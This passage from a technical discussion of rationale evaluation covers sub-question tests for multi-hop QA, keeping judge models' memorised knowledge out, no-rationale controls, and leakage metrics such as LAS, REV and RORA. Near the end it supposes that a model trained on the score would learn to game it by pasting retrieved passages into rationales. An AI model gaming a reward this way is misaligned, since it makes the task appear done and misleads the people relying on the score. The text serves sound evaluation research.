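The second sub-question in SubQA contains the answer to the first. Anyone who sees "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for End of Days?" next to the question about the Schwarzenegger film can guess the film without reading the rationale. This matters little in Lee and colleagues' version, where GPT-4o has all the reference answers anyway, but it is a serious problem if a reader (a person or model) has to answer the sub-questions from the rationale without seeing the reference answers.

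*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how MuSiQue's released sub-questions avoid this by putting a placeholder such as "#1" where an earlier answer belongs. The reader fills in its own earlier answer, so one mistake can make all the later answers wrong. In Gu and colleagues' tests, models answering directly got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own earlier answers, 4.7 percentage points more than when they received the correct ones. It is usually better to name the entity and ask each sub-question in a separate request, so the reader doesn't see the others. Naming the college also means that the rationale must connect it with Lacoste to pass. If the sub-question only asked for a European city, the invented rationale about the south of France would pass.

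### Comparison questions

SubQA contains no comparison questions, which make up about 20% of HotpotQA according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). Lee and colleagues' scores therefore don't measure how well StepER explains comparisons, although its training included them. One worked example in Lee and colleagues' prompts is "Which band formed first, Sponge Cola or Hurricane No. 1?" The natural sub-questions are when Sponge Cola formed (1998) and when Hurricane No. 1 formed (1996).

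Neither date is the answer to the main question, so comparisons largely avoid the overlap with accuracy. But a rationale could give both dates correctly, pick the wrong band and still get full marks. Simple comparisons are also easy to split into sub-questions. On a different dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters recovered 98% of the links between steps in simple comparisons. The model recovered only 31% when it first had to find a bridge entity on each side, for example to tell whether the directors of two films come from the same country. An evaluator could add simple comparisons with little extra work, but should report them separately.

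### A checklist for accepting a set

Before using a set, an evaluator should take a sample of about 50 questions and check that:

- each sub-question makes sense by itself and has one correct answer in the source material;
- the reference answers include common variants, such as "SCAD" for the college, and the matching rule is settled before any scoring;
- a person who hasn't seen the sub-questions can write a good explanation that passes them;
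- no sub-question is answerable from its own wording, by arithmetic, or from another sub-question that the reader can see;
- the records mark which sub-questions repeat the main answer, so that their scores can be reported separately;
- the mix of question types matches the questions on which the model's explanations will be used.

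## Keeping outside knowledge out

The sub-question test works only if the judge relies on the rationale alone, which is hard for language models because they have memorised so many facts. A judge that has memorised facts about the campus in Lacoste can answer the second sub-question once Vanilla-KD's rationale names the college. It may then pass a rationale that never mentions Lacoste, in which case Vanilla-KD would score 1, the same as StepER.

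GPT-4o, the judge in the StepER paper, has enough outside knowledge for this to matter. In a baseline that Lee and colleagues ran without retrieved passages, its responses contained the reference answer for 48% of HotpotQA questions and 28.5% of MuSiQue questions. Those are multi-hop questions, so GPT-4o can probably answer an even larger share of the sub-questions without the rationale.

### What a reader may know

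Nobody can read a text without some outside knowledge. Even StepER's rationale relies on the reader knowing that France is in Europe. The StepER prompt forbids external knowledge but doesn't define it, so the judge has to decide whether this fact counts.

It is better to write down which unstated facts a reader may use before scoring begins. One workable rule allows a fact if nearly everyone in the rationale's intended audience knows it and it doesn't answer the sub-question by itself. This rule allows "France is in Europe" but excludes "The Savannah College of Art and Design has a campus in Lacoste," which fails both conditions.

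Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a rationale described the college as having a campus in the French village where the Marquis de Sade had his castle. Few readers know that this village is Lacoste, so the rationale should fail even though the fact about Sade isn't about the college. Conversely, if a sub-question is which country Belfast is in, readers can't be allowed to use their own knowledge of the answer, however well known it is, because they wouldn't need the rationale.

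Examples in the prompt can show a judge how much inference to allow. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had a model judge whether retrieved passages contained the answers to sub-questions. Their instructions accept an answer that needs "minor inference", and six worked examples show what counts as minor. One asks where Trey Parker was born and supplies a passage that mentions him only as a creator of *South Park*. The correct verdict is "no", although most large models could name his birthplace. An evaluator testing rationales could add the France example as a "yes" and the Sade example as a "no".

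### Telling the judge to ignore what it knows

The cheapest safeguard is an instruction like the one in the StepER prompt. It helps somewhat, but models don't follow it reliably.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this with six models. They first found factual answers that each model gave consistently, even when they reworded the question. They then wrote passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, an absurd passage might attribute the grooves to a dance party. In one of the tasks, the model had to answer only from the passage, not from its own knowledge.

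Every model did best when the passage agreed with what the model already knew. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones. Changing the strength of the instructions altered the scores but not this pattern. Repeating the passage several times helped models stick to it, so an evaluator could try including the rationale twice.

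Judge models also do not reliably follow reference answers that contradict what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them mark answers against a supplied reference answer, which was replaced with a false one in half the trials. If the true answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person from the same dataset. A judge that followed instructions would mark "Lehmann" correct whenever the reference answer was Lehmann.

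When the reference answer was swapped, GPT-4o often failed to grade by it. On science questions with random swaps, its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is what it would have scored by marking every answer wrong. On the other three datasets, random swaps lowered its accuracy by 27 to 37 points. Plausible swaps lowered it by 8 to 22 points. Accuracy barely fell when the swapped reference matched a judge's prior beliefs, which is good evidence that those beliefs caused the failures.

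Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step before answering increased the loss from random swaps to 66.2 points, but reduced the smaller loss from plausible swaps.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their conclusion that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and a version of Qwen-3 trained to reason lost much less than the ordinary version. The large gap that Sun and colleagues found for the newer GPT-5.2 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than answering a question from a passage that one believes to be nonsense.

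Both studies tested conflicts, where the text contradicts what the model learned in training. This covers a rationale containing a false statement, or an outdated reference answer. For instance, if a sub-question asked for the college's Asian location, a judge might reject "Hong Kong" because it learned in training that the campus closed in 2020. Vanilla-KD's rationale, however, doesn't mention Lacoste at all, so there is no statement in the text to contradict what the judge learned. An instruction may well be less effective in that case, but neither study measured this.

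### Hiding the reference answers

In the StepER test, GPT-4o's prompt includes the reference answers, which contain "Lacoste", so the model doesn't need to recall it. An evaluator can leave those answers out and ask only whether the rationale answers the sub-question.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that whether a reference answer helps a judge depends on the task. They had a judge look for errors in news summaries and in short answers to questions, and varied what other material it received. The source was the news article for the summaries and a supporting text for the short answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

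| What the judge saw besides the text under review | News summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

For news summaries, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, and 70% when it also saw a reference summary. An article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge seems to have treated anything missing from the reference summary as an error. Questions with one correct answer don't have this problem.

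Reference answers are useful for marking answers but risky for deciding whether a rationale supports them. For these results, Kumar and colleagues asked their judge whether an answer was right. Sub-questions also have one correct answer, but the sub-question test requires the judge to decide whether a text contains that answer as well. A judge that has just read "Lacoste, France" already has the fact it is supposed to look for.

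A judge can still generate its own answers when the reference answers are hidden. Without access to the source, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 54% of correct short answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. They suspect the question led the judge to generate an answer and compare the text with it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

Mo and colleagues hid the expected answers from their judge, GPT-4.1-mini. They gave it 6,404 sub-questions from MuSiQue, each with the Wikipedia passages a search program had retrieved so far. The judge marked 49.1% of the sub-questions as answered by the passages. A simpler check, which only looked for the expected answer's text in the passages, passed 59.8%. This check is too lenient because a name can appear without the fact that matters. For example, it would pass the invented rationale about studying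 art in the south of France, which contains "Lacoste, France" but never links it to the college.

Their method works less well on rationales than on Wikipedia passages. When a Wikipedia passage answers the sub-question, the answer is rarely wrong. Rationales contain false statements more often, and a judge without the reference answer could reasonably accept the rationale that names the Rhode Island School of Design.

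### A blind reader and a separate marker

One solution is to have one model, the reader, answer the sub-questions and another, the marker, mark the answers. The reader receives the rationale and a single sub-question, and replies with a short answer or "not stated". The marker receives that reply and the reference answer, but not the rationale, so it can't credit the rationale for a fact that the reader didn't report.

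A careful reader given Vanilla-KD's rationale would answer "Savannah College of Art and Design" to the first sub-question and "not stated" to the second. If given the rationale with the wrong college, it would answer "Rhode Island School of Design", which the marker would reject. So the replies also show whether a rationale omits a fact or gets it wrong, which the StepER scoring doesn't do.

The reader can still answer from memory. Making it cite a sentence from the rationale for each answer should discourage this, and it lets people check the answer quickly. A reader that replied "Lacoste" to Vanilla-KD's rationale would have no sentence to cite. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar requirement on a judge that looked for errors, numbering the sentences of the source and requiring a citation for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge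 still found almost as many real errors.

The marker's beliefs can also affect the marking. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question asks whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the passage says yes but recommends sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though the reference answer was "Yes". A program that compares words would avoid such judgments, but it would reject "SCAD" in place of the college's full name. An evaluator can let the program accept the obvious matches and send only the rest to a model.

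### Running the test without the rationale

None of these set-ups shows how much the reader already knew. To find out, one can put the same sub-questions to the same reader with the rationale removed. The difference is the gain:

gain = score with the rationale − score without it

Suppose two models, A and B, each write rationales for the same 100 questions, and a reader attempts their 200 sub-questions three times, once with A's rationales, once with B's and once with none.

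| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the rationale | 54 | 52 |
| Right only with the rationale | 90 | 72 |
| Right only without the rationale | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong both times | 50 | 68 |
| Score with the rationale | 72% | 62% |
| Score without the rationale | 30% | 30% |
| Gain | 42 points | 32 points |

The reader gets 60 sub-questions right from memory, so a score of 72% greatly overstates what A's rationales contribute. The six sub-questions it gets right only without A's rationale are worth reading, because in some of them the rationale may have misled the reader. For example, Vanilla-KD's rationale could suggest Savannah to someone who would otherwise have said Lacoste.

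A leads B by 10 points in both score and gain, because the score without a rationale is the same for both. Subtracting that score therefore never changes a ranking, as long as the questions and the reader stay the same. The subtraction is more useful for judging whether a single score is impressive, or for comparing scores from different datasets or readers.

The gain also underrates rationales about well-known facts. A's rationales may have contained the answer in all 54 cases where the reader was right both times, but those cases add nothing to the gain. An alternative is to count only the 140 sub-questions that the reader missed without a rationale. A then scores 90 out of 140 (64%) and B scores 72 (51%), which widens A's lead to 13 points.

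*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that must answer questions about long case files, uses a filter of this kind. Three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the files, and the filter removed as guessable any question that at least two of them got right. The same models did poorly without the files on the remaining 1,414 questions, but the paper points out that this was bound to happen because the filter had removed the questions they could answer. Anyone who drops sub-questions this way should measure the no-rationale score before filtering, or with a different reader.

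#### Details of the control

If the control run gives the reader a blank rationale and the prompt says "use only the rationale", a reader that follows this instruction will reply "not stated" every time. The control score will then be close to zero, even if the reader fills gaps from memory whenever it has some text to work with. Letting the reader use its memory in the control run, as *RECON* did, is safer because it will, if anything, underestimate the gain from the rationale.

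The control should omit the rationale rather than substitute one from another question. Kumar and colleagues had two models answer questions with no supporting text, and the models got 32% and 45% right. With text that belonged to a different question, both fell to 20%. Using unrelated rationales as the control could therefore lower the control score and inflate the measured gain.

A judge that only rules "answerable" or "not answerable" also needs the control, because the wording of a sub-question can hint at the verdict even when the judge can't answer it. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict their judge's verdicts. It was right 63.6% of the time from the sub-question alone and 79.4% with the passages, compared with 50.9% for always giving the more common verdict. Some of the hints probably come from a sub-question's place in the chain, because the search program found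 the facts for early steps more often than for later ones.

### Invented and altered facts

Changing the facts also makes memory useless. An evaluator could rename Comic Book Girl 19, her college and the village of Lacoste throughout the rationale, the sub-questions and the reference answers. The college might become the "Maddox Institute of Illustration" and Lacoste "Saint-Avrel, France". No reader has memorised where the Maddox Institute has a campus, so a correct answer has to come from the text.

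France should keep its name, because the reader needs to know which continent it is on. Automatic renaming can easily go wrong. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger et al., 2026) replaced names in a large body of text with labels such as "PERSON184". The program it used missed 10% to 13% of the names and usually gave two labels to someone who appeared under two names, such as "Barack Obama" and "President Obama". If a rationale used the college's full name in one sentence and "SCAD" in the next, the same program could break the link the test is meant to detect. With only a few hundred short rationales, people can check the replacements.

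The evaluator could instead keep the real names and alter a fact, for example by moving the college's French campus to Toulouse. If the reader still answers "Lacoste", it must be using its memory. Altered facts are therefore good for catching a reader that ignores the text, but less suitable for scoring rationales, because a reader that resists the false statement would lower the score of a rationale that states it clearly. A reader should be less likely to resist statements about invented names. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that judges had more trouble accepting a false reference when it named someone famous than someone obscure.

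### A weaker reader

A small model knows fewer facts than a large one, and it may read short, simple rationales nearly as well. In Kumar and colleagues' question-answering experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 31.6% right with no supporting text and 92.6% with all of it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got 44.6% and 94.8%. Llama scored 13 points lower than Haiku from memory but only about 2 points lower with the text, so the text raised its score more, by 61 points compared with 50.

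But small models can still answer many questions from what they learned in training. In Lee and colleagues' tests without retrieved passages, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's responses contained the reference answer for 35% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 46% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The no-rationale control is therefore still needed with a smaller reader.

Cohen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text with the names replaced. These models could recall almost no facts about named people and places, but they read supplied text at least as well as ordinary models of the same size and training. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, a model with 1.7 billion parameters got 53.8% right, compared with 47.7% for its ordinary counterpart. At around 54% accuracy, however, these models would still miss too many answers that a rationale does contain.

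The exact choice of small reader may not matter much for ranking models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models. They gave partial traces to two small models and measured how often each could finish the problem. The two readers ranked the 12 models very similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings from a somewhat stronger third reader had correlations with theirs of between 0.80 and 0.96. But finishing a problem is a different task from answering sub-questions, so an evaluator should still try two readers.

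A reader can also be too weak to have the background knowledge that the rule allows. Roytburg and colleagues found that in mathematics, traces that helped small models finish problems were also easier for small models to verify. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship vanished after they adjusted for trace length, which they attribute to the small models' lack of scientific knowledge. If a reader doesn't know what a catalyst is, its results on a chemistry rationale would mostly reflect that gap rather than the quality of the rationale. A short quiz on the permitted background can rule this out.

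For most purposes, it is reasonable to use the smallest model that passes such a quiz as the blind reader, and to have it cite sentences from the rationale and also attempt every sub-question without the rationale. Inventing facts takes more work, and becomes worthwhile when the reader scores high without the rationale.

### Checking the verdicts against people

Whichever set-up one chooses, people should score a sample of the same rationales under the same background rule. Mo and colleagues compared their judge with human verdicts on 200 sub-questions, 100 from each class. They agreed on 92%. Two raters who split their verdicts evenly would agree half the time by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this:

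κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge was stricter than the people. If the 100 sub-questions from each class were sampled using the judge's own verdicts, people overturned 12% of its "not answerable" verdicts and 4% of its "answerable" ones. Applying those rates to all 6,404 sub-questions raises the answerable share from 49.1% to about 53%, still well below the 59.8% from text matching. The same correction would work for a set of rationales.

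People also disagree with one another, so at least two should score each item. On 50 replies involving conflicts between a passage and a model's beliefs, Sun and colleagues found a kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and human raters, compared with 0.90 among the human raters themselves. An evaluator should deliberately include difficult cases like these, especially rationales that name the right entity but omit the fact, because a judge is more likely to answer from memory on them.

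Verdicts about missing facts should also be related to whether models answer correctly. Mo and colleagues counted the steps, or hops, in each question for which the retrieved passages lacked the needed fact. The system's final-answer accuracy was 68.7% with no unsupported hops, 52.9% with one, 44.9% with two, 38.8% with three and 8.5% with four. The trend is reassuring, but the last figure represents only 4 correct answers out of 47. Questions with four unsupported hops also have at least four hops, which makes them harder anyway. The counts came from the small classifier, not the judge, and they describe passages, so they don't establish that the same trend holds for rationales.

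### Deleting a needed step

A more direct check is to remove the sentence that answers a sub-question and see whether the score drops. In StepER's rationale, this means deleting the sentence about Hong Kong and Lacoste and also the closing line, which names Lacoste again. The rationale should then still pass the first sub-question but fail the second. If it passes both, the judge is supplying Lacoste from its own knowledge.

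Mittal and Arike (2026) ran a similar check in *C²-Faith*, and the judges did poorly. They took 450 solutions to math problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle. Three model judges then rated how complete each solution was, from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 produced reference ratings with access to the original solution and the deleted steps.

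| Judge | Mean rating, 10% deleted | Mean rating, 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 2.91 |
| Reference | 3.47 | 2.17 |

The judges still gave about 3 out of 4 when most of the middle was missing. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which is a weakness because it is unknown whether people would have given the same ones. Gaps in mathematics are also easier to fill, since a capable judge can often infer a missing step from the steps around it. A judge can't infer where a college has its campuses, but it may remember. A sub-question is more specific than a request to rate completeness, so it should make omissions easier to notice, and the deletion check would test whether it does.

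A judge could pass this check by being harsh about everything, so a second check is needed for false alarms. In a related experiment, Mittal and Arike replaced one step of each solution with an illogical one. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most replaced steps, at 94.7%, but it also objected to 29.6% of the steps left intact. o4-mini caught 92.0% and objected to 10.4% of the intact steps. For rationales, an evaluator can delete a sentence that no sub-question depends on, such as StepER's remark that the college is in Savannah, Georgia, and confirm that the score stays the same.

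## Telling an explanation from a stated answer or a copied source

A rationale can get full marks on the sub-question test without explaining anything, even when the reader has no outside knowledge. The score depends on whether the rationale contains certain facts, and a model can include them by simply stating the answer or copying the source.

One way a rationale can score well without explaining the answers is to state them without connecting them to anything, which is called answer leakage. For the Comic Book Girl 19 question, a leaking rationale might read "Savannah College of Art and Design. Lacoste, France." It doesn't mention a degree or say that the college has a location in Lacoste. A lenient judge that looks for the reference answers would find both and score it 1, while a strict reader would score it 0 because it supports neither answer.

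A rationale can also score well by copying the retrieved passages. Suppose Vanilla-KD had pasted in the passages about Massey and her college before concluding, as it did, that the answer is Savannah, Georgia. Its score would rise from 0.5 to 1, because the pasted text mentions her degree and lists Lacoste.

| Rationale | Main answer | Lenient judge | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is Lacoste, France" | correct | 0.5 | 0 |
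| Both answers, unconnected | correct | 1 | 0 |
| Both passages, then "Savannah, Georgia" | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| StepER's | correct | 1 | 1 |

Strictness solves the problem of stated answers but not of copied sources, because the copied facts are in the text. Because its main answer is wrong, the copied response doesn't count toward RI, but it does count in full toward SQA. Copying is also harder to object to, since a good explanation has to repeat some of its source.

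### Earlier metrics for answer leakage

Researchers were working on leakage well before the sub-question test existed. They started from simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer:

simulatability = acc(ŷ | x, e) − acc(ŷ | x)

Here x is the question, e is the explanation, ŷ is the model's answer, and acc is the share of answers that the observer predicts correctly. The observer can be a person or another model.

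Wiegreffe and colleagues used a variant in which the observer predicts the correct answer instead of the model's answer. On CoS-E, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions with explanations, explanations written by people raised the observer's accuracy by 21.3 points, while those from a model that produced its answer and explanation together lowered it by 6.2 points. For sub-questions, this variant is the same as the gain over the no-rationale control, and a rationale that merely states the answer still gets credit.

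Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They class an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They then calculate simulatability separately for the leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results:

LAS = ½ (simulatability when leaking + simulatability when not leaking)

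The equal weights matter because most explanations leak. By their estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E do. The observer predicted 92.3% of the answers on these questions with one model's explanations and 90.1% with human explanations. But LAS was −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for humans, which suggests that much of the observer's success with the model's explanations came from leakage.

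The equal weights also give a small group a lot of influence. If 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve prediction by 5 points, while the other ten improve it by 25, the ordinary average is 7 points and the LAS is 15, of which 12.5 points come from the ten.

Asking people to rate the explanations wouldn't solve the problem. Hase and colleagues found that leakage was the strongest predictor of how highly crowd workers rated an explanation.

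LAS doesn't transfer directly to sub-questions, because a rationale is supposed to reveal the sub-answers. An evaluator could instead group the rationales by whether a reader can name the main answer from the rationale alone, and report the first sub-question's score for each group. A low score in the group where the reader can name it would mean that many of those rationales state the answer without establishing the bridge entity.

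#### Comparing a rationale with an empty one

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with an empty one that only restates the question and answer as a sentence. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty rationale is that they keep fresh in the refrigerator. One trained model predicts the answer y from the empty rationale b, and another predicts it from b together with the real rationale r:

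REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

A positive score means that r adds information in favour of the answer. On ECQA, another set of everyday questions, the empty rationales scored high on LAS and on the variant by Wiegreffe and colleagues, but low on REV. However, REV doesn't measure whether the answer is right. GPT-3 answered 77% of one set of questions correctly and LaMDA, another large language model, answered 59%, but LaMDA had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92.

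Running the sub-question test on empty rationales would show how much credit a model can get for restating the answer. In the running example, the empty rationale would be "The college that gave Comic Book Girl 19 her degree has a European location in Lacoste, France." This sentence fails the first sub-question because it doesn't name the college, but a lenient judge would probably pass it on the second, for a score of 0.5.

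REV's subtraction is less useful for a single sub-question, because the restated version can be the same fact the rationale should contain. The restated version of the first sub-question, for example, is "The Savannah College of Art and Design gave Comic Book Girl 19 her degree".

#### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, take a more elaborate approach. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, which reveals the words that give it away. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what remains useful in every one of them. The score is:

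RORA = average of [log p₁(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)]

where p₁ comes from this evaluator and p₀ from a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the metrics on yes-or-no questions, using human-written facts as the good rationales. They then added the answer to those facts, restated the question and answer as in REV, or gave the answer alone. The metrics use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

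| Rationale | Wiegreffe and colleagues' variant | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

RORA is the only metric that scores both sets of facts higher than both empty rationales. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, and when every rationale leaks, LAS is undefined because one of its two groups is empty. But when Jiang and colleagues scored rationales from four language models, Wiegreffe and colleagues' simpler variant ranked the models in the same order as RORA and the human raters. Leakage may matter less for ranking models than for judging what a particular rationale contributes.

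RORA would be awkward to use with sub-questions because rewriting a rationale for each possible answer is easy when the answers are yes and no, but not when the answer could be any college or city. A simpler alternative is to mask the main answer wherever it appears and then ask the first sub-question.

An evaluator can't assume that masking a few words of an explanation hides the answer. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect AI-written text and explain each verdict. A separate classifier could recover the verdict from 99.97% of the explanations, and from 99.82% after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human". This isn't necessarily leakage, since the rest of an explanation ought to support its verdict.

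### How much readers rely on the stated answer

Two 2026 studies of how models use a finished rationale seem to disagree about how much the stated answer matters.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models school maths problems with worked solutions that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24". Changing the numbers and operations in the last third of each solution cut the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same kind of change lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the answer line.

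Garcia then left the reasoning intact and made only the last line wrong:

| Model | Accuracy, correct last line | Accuracy, wrong last line | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 96% | 94% | 1% |

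The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of size, because the first three models were given a stronger version of the wrong line than the last two. With the weaker version, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen still repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time, far more than the largest model did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen repeated the wrong answer only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question.

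Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a rationale and another answer the question given that rationale. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, mainly on multiple-choice questions. For one pairing, they removed every sentence that stated the answer, which accounted for roughly 3% to 11% of the words. This had no detectable effect on accuracy for general-knowledge or medical questions and lowered it by about half a point for logic questions. By comparison, the full rationales raised accuracy on the general-knowledge questions from 58.3% to 84.3%.

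These results mostly don't conflict, because removing an answer is different from contradicting it. In Garcia's tests, too, the smallest Qwen got 96% right without an answer line and the largest got every problem right, though the 7-billion-parameter version fell from about 61% to 27%. A model that can often work out the answer itself can still repeat a wrong answer it is given. Wang and Wei have good evidence that copying a stated answer isn't the main reason rationales help, but it doesn't show that models ignore an answer line when there is one.

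Another of Wang and Wei's experiments shows a real difference. When they replaced the correct option's words in the rationale with words from a wrong option, the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. This may be because they changed words within the rationale rather than writing a false last line, or because their models are newer. Testing those models with Garcia's false last lines would help show which explanation is right.

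Small readers are useful for the sub-question test because they have memorised fewer facts, but Garcia's results are a reason for caution about them. Suppose a rationale lists Lacoste among the college's locations but ends with "So the answer is: Savannah, Georgia". A small reader asked for the European city may well reply "Savannah", so a closing line can lower a score as well as raise it.

#### Shuffled words and copied passages

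Wang and Wei also shuffled the rationales. With another pairing, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 49.9% without a rationale and 84.2% with one. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%, and shuffling all the words still left it at 69.6%. Models evidently benefit a lot from a rationale's words even when the words no longer form statements. An evaluator could shuffle the words in a few rationales and score them again. If the reader still answers most of the sub-questions, it is probably matching names rather than checking the claims about them.

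In another control, they replaced the rationales with Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length, which gave almost no benefit. They chose those passages for their topic, whereas the search in StepER is meant to find the facts that answer the question. When that search succeeds, a rationale copied from the results can still score well, so this control doesn't rule out copying.

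### Asking for the answer without the question

Another way to examine a rationale is to hide the question. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a rationale sufficient if a model picks the same answer option with and without the question:

sufficiency = 1 if argmax P(A | R) = argmax P(A | Q, R), and 0 otherwise

Q is the question, R is the rationale, and argmax picks the option A with the highest probability. Hase and colleagues use almost the same calculation to identify leakage. They control for cases where a reader can get the answer from the rationale alone, while the other study counts these as a strength. Both approaches are reasonable, because a complete explanation and a bare answer would each pass the test.

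Wan and colleagues remove the last concluding sentence before they calculate the probabilities. This helps, but models often state a conclusion earlier too. On one set of everyday questions, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters picked the option that its rationale supported 96% of the time when at least one step stated a conclusion, and 82% of the time when none did. The stated conclusions may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups contain different questions and the model stated conclusions more often on questions where it was already confident of an answer.

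Hiding the question can also make a good explanation score poorly. Wiegreffe and colleagues' model chose the correct option 68.6% of the time when it saw only the human explanations in a later version of CoS-E, and 80.8% when it also saw the question. One explanation in the dataset is that eating a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. It makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that the question is what the friends are trying to do.

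The sub-question test mostly avoids this because the reader gets a specific question about each fact. Pronouns can still be unclear. If a rationale begins "She has a degree from the Savannah College of Art and Design", a strict reader may refuse to assume that "she" is Comic Book Girl 19. Evaluators can ask models to write rationales that make sense on their own, or show the reader the main question too.

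### Steps for reducing the problem

An evaluator can add four steps to the test:

1. **Remove the concluding answer sentence.** Save the final answer first, since final-answer accuracy and RI depend on it. Also remove earlier statements such as "so the answer must be Lacoste", but keep any fact in the same sentence. StepER's rationale would still score 1, because it lists Lacoste as a location before it concludes. It is safer not to put anything in the gap. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, one model gave 58 of its 100 answers with the wrong sign.

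2. **Score the first sub-question separately.** A rationale that only states "Lacoste, France" gets 0 on it, and a bare list of names fails too if the reader has to cite a sentence that links the college to the degree.

3. **Report length and the share copied from sources.** One way to measure copying is to count the words that belong to runs of eight or more that also occur in the retrieved passages, and divide by the rationale's total. The pasted version of Vanilla-KD's rationale would come out near 100%. It also helps to run the test on the passages themselves. If a short rationale scores as well as several long passages, it has at least picked out the relevant facts.

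4. **Add decoy sub-questions.** These ask about facts that are in the passages but that the explanation doesn't need. One decoy could be "In which American city besides Savannah does the college have a location?" The pasted passages answer it (Atlanta), but StepER's rationale doesn't. If a reader gives "Atlanta" when it has only StepER's rationale, it is using its memory.

It is better to report the decoy score alongside the main score than to subtract it. StepER's rationale mentions Hong Kong, so it would answer a decoy about the college's Asian location. If an evaluator used both decoys and subtracted the share of decoys answered from the main score, StepER would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Vanilla-KD's original rationale answers neither decoy, so it would also get 0.5, although it never names the European city.

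Only the first step has been tested much. Garcia, Wang and Wei, and Wan and colleagues all removed answer statements, but in other kinds of test. The other three steps are proposals.

### Using the score as a training reward

These weaknesses matter more if developers train a model to maximise the score than if they only use it for evaluation. Pasting every passage into the rationale is an easy way to raise the score, so training would reinforce it. This is less of a concern for StepER's published results, because its training imitated a teacher's rationales and didn't reward answers to sub-questions.

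Hase and colleagues anticipated a similar problem when they trained models to write explanations that help an observer. Their reward had two parts:

reward = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

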